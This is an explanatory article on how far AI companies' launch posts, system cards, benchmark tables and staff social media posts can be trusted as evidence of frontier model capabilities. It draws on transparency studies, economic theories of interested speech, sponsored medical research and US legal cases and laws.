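# Launch materials and social media posts as evidence of what frontier AI models can do

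## What is a capability claim, and where does the public first meet it?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do a certain task, or do it at a certain level. Examples are "this model can repair faults in real software" and "this model passes 46% of the tasks on a coding test". Most claims about frontier models, the most capable models of their day, start with the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A company announces a model with some scores and a few samples of its work, its employees post about it, and the press reports the news, often before anyone outside the company has had time to test the model. These announcements are frequent, with four companies releasing new models in one week around the start of September 2026, according to *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026).

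Launch material is anything a developer publishes to present a model or result. Most scores in it are first-party results, meaning the model's own developer reports them. Results reported by anyone else are third-party results.

### The kinds of source

The launch post is a page on the developer's website. Company staff write it, usually under the company's name alone, and no outside editor or referee has to approve it. Companies rarely describe how they check it internally. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which introduced two models on 12 October, is typical. It is a six-minute read with comparison results, some demonstrations, a passage on training, a note on who can use the models, and a link to a longer report. The company often also issues a press release for general readers. Meta's release, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, repeats the post's main claim but gives no scores.

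A benchmark table in the post or the longer report compares the new model's scores with those of other models. The developer picks the tests, the rivals and the settings. Meta's table for Muse Wonder had 14 rows and compared Meta's two models with three rivals, according to Park (2026) in *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* ("Meta launches Muse Wonder"), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. The rows included the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers, and a memory test that Meta runs in-house.

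Demonstrations show the model doing a single task, in a video or as something the reader can click on. Meta's demonstrations included a playable 3D kitchen game and a wedding seating chart. A demonstration is good evidence that the model did the task once, but the developer chooses both the task and the attempt to show, and readers usually can't tell how many earlier attempts failed.

The longer report is the system card, which some companies call a model card. The developer's researchers write it to document the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Again, no outsider has to approve it, though some cards include findings from outside testers. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 system and model cards totaling about 476,000 words; the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some cards consist mainly of benchmark scores, while others mostly cover safety tests or the decision to release the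 model. Meta's card for Muse Wonder was only 13 pages long, but it included a kind of capability claim that launch posts seldom lead with. According to Park's summary, Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reaches the company's "High" risk threshold in chemistry and biology.

An employee's post on social media is harder to classify. The author may be an executive repeating a slogan or a researcher describing a recent experiment, and readers usually cannot tell whether anyone else at the company reviewed the text first. In that busy week around the start of September, a post from the account of OpenAI's Greg Brockman included the phrase "moving into the AGI era" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks), and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, marked a release with "gemini who?", a dig at Google's model. Neither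 phrase names a task that anyone could test. Campsie and colleagues observed that even junior researchers' posts can now set off widespread alarm.

The last kind is the secondhand claim, which somebody repeats without having run the test or seen the result produced. News reports are the most common form. Their editors can confirm that the company made the claim but can rarely rerun a benchmark. The headline of Bell (2026), *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, attributes the claim to Meta, but reports can still lose details. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, relayed Wang's statement to Bloomberg that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work, and added that the claim came without published benchmarks, although Meta's post of the same day had them. Park, also writing secondhand, checked the table row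 by row against the model card and the developer documentation, and readers learned more from that forum post than from Meta's press release.

### What stands behind a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A task on a modern benchmark has an instruction, an environment (the files and programs the model can use) and a grader, which is often another program. Any of these can be faulty. The instruction may be "sort the records" while the grader accepts only descending order, or the grader may fail a correct program because its output lacks a final line break. Both examples come from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them. That figure may be somewhat high, because the agent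 also makes mistakes. When the researchers checked 11 of its findings on one benchmark by hand, about 73% were fully confirmed. Leaving out the flagged tasks changed the order of the models and raised average scores on two widely used benchmarks by nearly 10%.

The harness is the software and settings through which a tester gives a model its tasks and scores the answers. Changing the harness can change a score even if the model stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one of its tests and replaced the AI models that grade three others. Most scores on its index changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

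Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or computing time. It can change a score far more than a new grader does. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the same index on 27 October, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task.

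Test-data contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memorization. Testers guard against this by keeping tasks private, and private test sets or withheld answers make up 60% of the weight in version 5 of the index. Privacy helps less when a developer trains heavily on the kind of task found in popular benchmarks without copying any questions, which people in the field call "benchmaxxing".

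All this makes it risky to compare scores across two companies' tables, even when the benchmarks have the same name. It also means that a developer and an outsider can honestly report different scores for the same model. For example, Meta's table listed Muse Wonder Full at 57.5 on the coding test SWE-Marathon, while the benchmark's own leaderboard listed it at 53.1.

### Four assertions in one announcement

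On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists things the models did in testing before release, including formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. A reader may draw as many as four claims from this item, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

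1. The result is correct. A formal proof is a checkable output, a product of the model that others can test without the model. Whoever has the file can run the checker and need not trust Anthropic about anything.
2. The result came about in a certain way. "In 30 hours" is a production claim, as is any statement about which model did the work, how many attempts it made, and how much human help and computing it had. The finished file would pass the checker just as well if the work had taken 300 hours and a roomful of mathematicians. Evidence has to come from logs of the run, or from someone who repeats it.
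3. The model succeeds at a certain rate. The success rate is the number of solved problems divided by the number attempted, and a single triumph supplies only the top half of the fraction. A tester needs a list of problems drawn up in advance and a count of the failures.
4. The ability extends to other tasks. Perhaps a model that formalizes one famous proof can formalize most of them, or can check the logic of a contract. Finding out takes new tasks, preferably ones that the developer neither chose nor trained for.

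Anthropic explicitly stated only the first two. Readers tend to infer the others, and much of the confusion about launch claims probably starts with those inferences.

### How much an outsider can get at

Which of these assertions an outsider can test depends on access.

| Level of access | What the outsider has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer's statement | Comparing it with the developer's other statements |
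| Published outputs only | A proof, a software patch or some other product of the model | Testing whether that product is correct |
| Public use | The model, on the developer's terms | Measuring success rates on tasks of one's own |
| Early or privileged access | The model before its release, or a version closed to the public | The same measurements, sooner or with fewer safeguards in the way |
| Internal data | Logs, failed runs, training records | Confirming how a result came about and what the developer trained for |

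One launch can involve several of these levels. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everybody, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Meta sells Muse Wonder through its programming interface and charges by the amount of text processed. The stronger Muse Wonder Full is available only inside Meta's coding tool, on subscriptions from $50 a month, so nobody can rerun the tests behind its scores through the interface, as Park pointed out. Developers decide who gets early access. Meta gave Artificial Analysis access to Muse Spark 1.2 before its public release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

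A deeper level of access does not always include the shallower ones. For example, a tester with early access to a model can measure how often it proves theorems, but cannot check whether a celebrated proof is correct if the developer has not released it.

### The launch of Muse Wonder

In April 2026, a Meta executive told Axios that the company's first Muse Spark model was not a new state of the art (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). By October, Meta was writing that Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full "deliver state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks". Agentic tasks are jobs that a model carries out over many steps with the help of tools, such as working through an insurance claim. State of the art means the best result so far, and anyone using the term needs to specify on what.

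Meta's own table shows mixed results. By Park's count, Meta's two models came first on seven of the 14 rows, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on six of the other seven. One of those six was the Artificial Analysis index, where Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Muse Wonder Full scored 56. Most of Meta's first places went to Full. The ordinary Muse Wonder, the version outside developers can build on, beat all three rivals on four rows.

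Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis published a score that looks much worse for Meta. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), published on 9 November, gives Muse Wonder at maximum effort a 44 on the index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the same day, scores 65, the highest of 74 models in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The gap between 44 and 65 does not show that the October claim was false, because Fable 5.2 was not out when Meta made the claim and the 44 is Muse Wonder's score, not Full's. The difference between the 44 and the 56 in Meta's table is not a correction either, because Artificial Analysis had meanwhile replaced the version of the index that was current at the launch.

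Opus 5.5 is a fairer comparison because it was already in Meta's table. It scores 58 on the new version, 14 points above Muse Wonder. But the index covers much more than Meta's claim did. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score, and personal errands have no category of their own. The three knowledge-work tests are the closest match to "professional agentic tasks". When Artificial Analysis launched the new version, Muse Wonder Full led one of them, GDP.pdf, with 33%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led another, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the third with 78%, about ten points above the ordinary Muse Wonder. Third-party evidence therefore supports the claim that Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of the two models, was the best on some professional tasks as of October.

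Of the four assertions, the score of 44 tests how often the model succeeds. It is a weighted average over nine fixed sets of tasks, based mostly on the share of tasks the model gets right. Because the tasks are varied and many are private, the score also gives a little evidence of how far the ability extends, though Artificial Analysis cautions that the index may not apply directly to every use. The score is not evidence of whether the kitchen game works, which anyone can check by playing it, or of how many attempts the game took.

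Meta made a separate claim about tasks it had not targeted in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model for particular work. Its researchers plotted scores on targeted tasks against scores on untargeted ones. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend of an earlier Meta model would predict. An outsider can test the model on tasks that look unfamiliar, but only Meta's training records can show which tasks were in fact unfamiliar.

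## Why is the developer's own account often the only public evidence?

Developers publish plenty of test results but much less of what an outsider would need to repeat the tests. This imbalance predates today's launch posts. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that developers release a one- or two-page record with each model. They were mainly worried about bias. Outsiders had discovered only after release that commercial face recognition made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, so the card was to break down error rates by groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal "proprietary training techniques", and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

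OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains pages of scores, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers. But it omits the model's size and the details of its architecture, the hardware and computing time, and how OpenAI built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" and promised further details to some third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

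People outside OpenAI had to guess the model's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimates a likely size from OpenAI's published performance curves. A model that big would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. Either the estimate was wrong or OpenAI had far more data than anyone had reported using, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

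The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks how much companies disclose, using 100 yes-or-no items. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average of 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The drop from 2024 partly reflects a harder test, since 55 of the items were new and only 9 carried over unchanged. Some information also disappeared. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

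Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results with their models. Two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, also published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers could not rule out that the models had been trained on the questions. Wan and colleagues note that companies have a commercial reason to publish scores, which help sell the product.

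### Models and tests that outsiders cannot run

Every model goes through a period when only its developer can use it. Google says its process may start with internal testing, then extend to trusted outside testers, and then to a small portion of users. Some models never get past the internal stage. Companies can also keep results internal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had over 100 unpublished results.

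Companies also use their models to speed up their own AI research, and outsiders can hardly observe this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that the labs are best placed to measure the speed-up. They add that a lab may not want to share the figures, or even collect them, if its competitors do not, and may also fear regulators and bad publicity. Outsiders would then have to infer the speed-up from indirect signs, which the RAND group considers far less reliable.

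Other models are released only to selected partners. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026, citing its hacking ability. The partners can test the model, but everyone else depends on what they and Anthropic choose to publish. The number of people with this kind of access is often unclear. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed it.

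Outsiders cannot run some tests even on a public model, because developers keep the questions secret to guard against contamination. Unless Meta shares the questions and scoring rules of its in-house memory test, for example, nobody else can produce a comparable score. Sarma and colleagues want organizations outside the labs to hold private test sets under strict access controls. Readers would still have to trust the organization holding the questions, but it would not be selling the model.

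Outside testing is also expensive, especially for agents, which may work on a single task for hours. Anthropic published a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, averaged over 25 trials. The test has 500 tasks, so an outsider would have to pay for 12,500 attempts to repeat the measurement exactly. A single pass would cost a twenty-fifth as much and might be enough to catch a large error, but the result would be noisier, so a small difference from Anthropic's figure would not show that the figure was wrong.

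A company can give an evaluator access to its internal data and still limit what the public learns. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, found most informative in its November 2026 assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

### Research that arrives after the next model

Academic researchers can test a model at length once it is on public sale, but their results usually appear too late to settle arguments about its launch. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. The median publication appeared 474 days after the release of the newest model it evaluated. Among 2026 publications on models with a known successor, 97% came out after the successor did.

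Most of this delay comes before peer review. For 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and review, revision and production then took a median of 137 days. For preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, the newest model was a median of 218 days old. Gabashvili compared different papers, not two versions of the same paper, so the difference may arise because researchers who post preprints work faster or choose newer models.

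Medicine has a similar problem. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), studies published in the second quarter of 2026 came out an average of about six quarters after the newest model family they named, and this lag had been growing by nearly four weeks each quarter.

Some of the lag comes from researchers' choice of model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Where they could, they used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies heavily on estimated test dates, because most papers do not state when they tested the models. Among the 746 papers with a stated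 date and a model scored on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. Researchers may have picked older or smaller models because they were cheaper or easier to get, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not test for reasons. They suggest that research funders should pay for access to current models.

They also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers tested particular models. This can lead readers to underestimate newer models, the opposite of the error a launch post can cause. If a 2026 paper reports that "AI" fails at some diagnosis, based on tests of a small model from 2024, that is no evidence against a company's claim about the model it released last week.

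Models can also change while a study is under way. Six of the companies in the transparency index, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so it is hard for outsiders to be sure they are testing the same model twice. In an earlier review of 761 studies that Gabashvili drew on, 210 entries identified the baseline model only as "ChatGPT", a name that has covered many different models. In 11 of the journal articles, the newest model came out after the journal had received the manuscript. A few of these may be date errors, but authors probably also added newer models during revision.

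### What outsiders had published about GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much outside evidence can accumulate after a release. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of published test results and looked at what was missing from them. To decide what a reader needs to know about a score, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run tests or use the results. They gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. Their software matched the different names people use for the same model or benchmark. It also flagged results with missing settings and benchmarks with thin documentation, recorded whether the developer or someone else had reported each score, and marked scores that differed by more than 5%.

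On 4 June 2026, about ten months after GPT-5 came out, the database held 213 results for it on 118 benchmarks, from 19 organizations. The developer supplied 27 of these (13%), and outsiders supplied the other 186 with no central body assigning the work. So for a popular public model, the developer's own results soon become a small part of the evidence.

Most of the results were hard to repeat. Of the 213, 202 (95%) lacked at least one of two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer, and the maximum length of the output. At least 175 of those 202 came from outsiders. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both outsiders and developers had reported. Outsiders gave about 17% of the basic settings on average, and developers gave none. Missing settings matter because scores for the same model on the same benchmark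 can vary a lot. Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Some benchmarks had no outside results at all. One was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose scores are often cited in arguments about how good models are at mathematics. Most of its problems are private, which may explain the gap. Another was HumanEval, an old coding test that anyone can download, so testers have probably just lost interest in it. The database is incomplete, so "first-party only" means that nobody had added an outside score to it, and one may exist elsewhere. Still, even a score that people cite often may not have been checked by anyone outside the developer.

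Most models get far less attention than GPT-5. Across the database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, either the developer or an outsider. Results from the developer alone were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare on safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. The high cost of agent tests may explain this pattern, though Reuel and colleagues did not test that explanation. None of the agent results included both a description of the agent's plan and the limits on its run, which anyone repeating the test would need.

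### Days, or as long as the model stays private

How long outsiders depend on the developer's account varies with what they want to know. For a public model's benchmark scores, they may depend on it for only days. Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026, and by 27 October Artificial Analysis had its own results for both versions. When a developer gives testers early access, outside scores can appear on launch day.

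For an unreleased model, the public depends on the developer's account until the developer chooses to release the model or give an evaluator access. A reporter can get an independent coding score for Muse Wonder by waiting two weeks, but waiting won't reveal how often a company's internal model fails. Even a later release may not let outsiders check the original result, because the public version can differ from the one that produced it.

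Questions about training and failed runs can go unanswered indefinitely. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests, though all had released their models.

### Reasons for withholding, and the replies

Safety is the strongest reason for holding back a whole model. If a model is good at finding ways to break into computers, limiting access gives defenders time to repair their software. This is a reason to keep the model from the general public, but not from every outside evaluator. Sarma and colleagues therefore call for governments and philanthropists to fund continuous testing outside the labs.

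Security is a weaker reason for withholding documents. Wan and colleagues point out that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, where one would expect secrecy to matter most. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

Competition and legal risk are harder to dismiss as reasons for secrecy. Publishing training methods helps a company's rivals, listing training data may help the plaintiffs in a copyright case, and reporting risks may increase the company's liability. Wan and colleagues reply that companies in similar conditions behave very differently. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency and satisfied every item on how it built its model. One company declined to take part because it thought this sort of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to other businesses, but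 the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

The IBM example has limited relevance to frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and a company that spends far more to stay at the frontier has more to lose by publishing its methods. The critics have a stronger case when they ask for test settings. A prompt, a time limit or a count of attempts would help an outsider check a score but would be of little use to a rival building a model. The main exception is a private test, because publishing its questions would spoil it.

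A company that discloses more than its rivals may put itself at a disadvantage, even if everyone would benefit from common rules. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose that companies make joint voluntary commitments to share figures on how much AI speeds up AI research, or that governments arrange agreements to share them.

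## How much weight does an interested party's statement deserve?

A strong launch brings a company customers, investors and recruits, so the company has a reason to announce good results whether or not it has them. Readers should discount its claims, but not all by the same amount. The right discount depends on how much more likely the company is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false.

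### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how this works. Suppose a company announces that its model can do some difficult task, and a reader had put the chance of this at 20% beforehand. Suppose also that the company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false, whether through error, flattering test settings or dishonesty. The reader's new probability is

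(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible claims, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. If companies announce 180 of the true claims and 240 of the false ones, an announced claim has a 180 in 420 chance of being true.

If the company also published a checkable output, such as a software patch, outsiders would soon expose a bad one. The company would therefore be much less likely to announce a false claim, say with probability 0.03. There would then be only 24 false announcements to 180 true ones, so the reader could be about 88% confident that an announced claim is true.

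These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often AI companies would announce something false. The ratio between the two announcement probabilities, three to one in the first case and thirty to one in the second, matters more than the exact figures. The 88% applies only until someone runs the check, which settles whether the output is correct.

When companies don't publish checkable outputs, a reader who believes every announcement is wrong 57% of the time and a reader who rejects every announcement is wrong 43% of the time, so neither approach is reliable. When companies do publish checkable outputs, the first reader is wrong 12% of the time and the second 88%.

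If a company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 whether or not its claim was true, a reader who gave the claim a 20% chance beforehand should still give it 20% afterward. Self-interest can therefore make a statement useless as evidence, but it does not make the statement evidence against the claim. Fifty news sites repeating a launch post also add no evidence if they would have repeated it whether or not it was true.

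### Cheap talk and silence

Economists worked out two theories of interested speech in the early 1980s, which differ in whether the listener can check what the speaker says.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled statements that nobody can check. A sender knows a fact, represented by a number from 0 to 1. A receiver hears the sender's message and then picks an action, also between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to match the fact, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Messages are free and nonbinding, so economists call this cheap talk.

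The sender cannot credibly report the exact number. If the receiver took reports at face value, the sender would inflate them, and the receiver would learn to mark them down. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender can at best indicate a range in which the fact lies, and that a larger bias allows fewer ranges. In their main example, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error. With a bias of 0.1, the sender wants an action 0.1 higher than the fact. At most two messages can then work, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose fact is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Senders with lower facts therefore prefer 0.15 and those with higher facts prefer 0.65, so neither gains by lying about the range. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from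 the messages.

Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model assumes a single exchange, free messages, and a receiver who can't check the claim but knows the sender's bias. Launch claims about publicly available AI models break most of these assumptions in the reader's favor, because outsiders can test the AI and the company will want people to believe its next launch too. The assumptions fit an employee's vague praise for an unreleased AI model much better. But unlike the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model, readers of launch material may often not know which way the bias runs. A company that wants investors to think its AI is very good at biology may want regulators to think it is weak, and both groups read the same system card.

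The other theory concerns facts that the listener can verify. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller who can stay silent but cannot lie without being caught. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If buyers assumed that a silent seller had average quality, 50, every seller above 50 would disclose. The silent sellers would then average 25, so everyone above 25 would disclose, and so on until only the worst had any reason to stay silent. Buyers should therefore treat silence as bad news. Similarly, in the Bayes example, if a reader knows that the company could have made the first announcement and did not, the probability falls from 20% to about 3%.

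This argument requires that the seller has the information, that buyers know this and can verify what is disclosed, and that disclosure itself puts no burden on the seller. AI developers often fail to meet these conditions. A lab may never have collected the figure, and publishing it can help rivals or spoil a private test. Some suspicion is still reasonable towards the 13 companies in the transparency index, none of which disclosed how far test questions overlapped with its training data. A company with a flattering figure could publish it without revealing the training data. But assuming the worst about all 13, as the strict theory implies, would go too far because the overlap is hard to measure.

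The theory works better when a company drops a popular public benchmark that it reported at its last launch. The test is cheap to run and outsiders can verify the score, so the omission is mild evidence that the score was poor. But companies sometimes report poor scores anyway. Anthropic kept a long-document test called MRCR in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, although the model did much worse on it than its predecessor. Anthropic said it was phasing out the test because the test did not reflect real use.

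### Sponsored research in medicine

No one has a good measurement of how much self-interest distorts AI launch claims. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where companies and independent groups both run trials of drugs and devices, so researchers can compare the outcomes. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. They included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

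Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). So if 60% of independent studies favored a product, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

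Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment). Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss whatever causes the bias. The bias may come from choices made before the trial starts, such as which rival drug to test against. An AI developer similarly chooses the rivals and settings in its benchmark table. They also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers), which is a reason to trust a company's table more than its summary of the table.

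More recent trials show a similar pattern. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 364 of 409 industry-sponsored trials, or 89%. The share was 92% where industry paid for everything and 80% where it shared the funding. Publishing the full trial protocol made no clear difference. These were the most cited trials, and successes probably attract more citations, so 89% is likely too high for trials in general.

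These numbers can't be used to correct AI scores. A ratio of 1.27 describes how often results favor the sponsor, so dividing a benchmark score by it would be a mistake. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between products, if companies mostly pay for trials of those that already look promising. Drug trials also face ethics boards and regulators, while no outsider has to approve a launch post. But AI claims can be checked sooner, because a rival can start testing a public model the same day, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years.

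*Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without help from the sponsor or its contractor in only one of them. Although the trials are called "sponsored", many were therefore closer to a developer testing its own model than to a company funding independent research.

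### Where the company makes the statement

The same false sentence can cost its author almost nothing in one place and a great deal in another.

| Place | Who answers for it | Main cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's personal post | The employee, and sometimes the company | Embarrassment, with legal risk if it misleads investors or customers |
| Company blog | The company | Lost reputation, and consumer-protection or securities cases over specific claims |
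| System card | The company | The same, with closer reading by researchers, and state penalties for some statements about risk |
| Report required by law | The company | Civil penalties |
| Securities filing | The company, and often its directors and signing officers | Investor lawsuits, enforcement by regulators and, for willful falsehood, prosecution |

A misleading claim can have legal consequences even when it is made in a social media post. In 2018 Elon Musk posted on Twitter that funding was "secured" to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. US courts seldom punish boasts too general for a reasonable person to rely on, so a slogan like "Moving into the AGI era" is probably safe. Publishing a false percentage is riskier, which is one reason a specific claim deserves more weight than a slogan.

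US regulators have brought several cases over false AI claims. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over AI claims that the agency found false. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Prosecutors alleged that Nate's AI, which supposedly completed purchases by itself, had an automation rate of effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines did the job by hand. Nate was a private company, so such charges are not limited to publicly traded firms.

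The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles deception of consumers, expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's 2025 case against Workado more closely resembles a dispute over a benchmark result. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text.

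None of these cases involved a frontier developer's benchmark score. Regulators accused small companies of making claims with little or no basis. It would be much harder to show that a large developer misled anyone by reporting a real score from a favorable harness, so the law discourages invented results more than flattering ones.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Developers with annual revenue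 above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

SB 53 covers a false claim that a model cannot help build a biological weapon, but usually not an inflated coding score. It requires developers to publish a report, which can be a system card, with each new frontier model. For large developers, the report must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as the reasons for redacting permit, and keep the full text for five years.

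A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments to the bill added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the $1 million limit applies to each violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. A reader commenting on the summary objected that the rule encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. The required reports limit that effect, but companies can still say less in interviews and blog posts.

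Statements about unreleased models are harder to obtain. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Companies make these statements under threat of penalty, but the law exempts them from public-records requests, so the public may never read them.

New York and Illinois have also enacted transparency laws for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California went further in 2026 and adopted what the governor's office calls the first US standards for independent AI audits, CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). Congress could still override some of these laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three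 years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

### Anthropic's filing of November 2026

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a registration statement with the SEC, on a form called the S-1. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. The cover carries the usual notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy. An S-1 deserves extra weight because, once the registration takes effect, investors can sue the company over a materially false statement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

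A week earlier, Anthropic's *S-1/A-2* had disclosed that the company had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling. It wrote that it had based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

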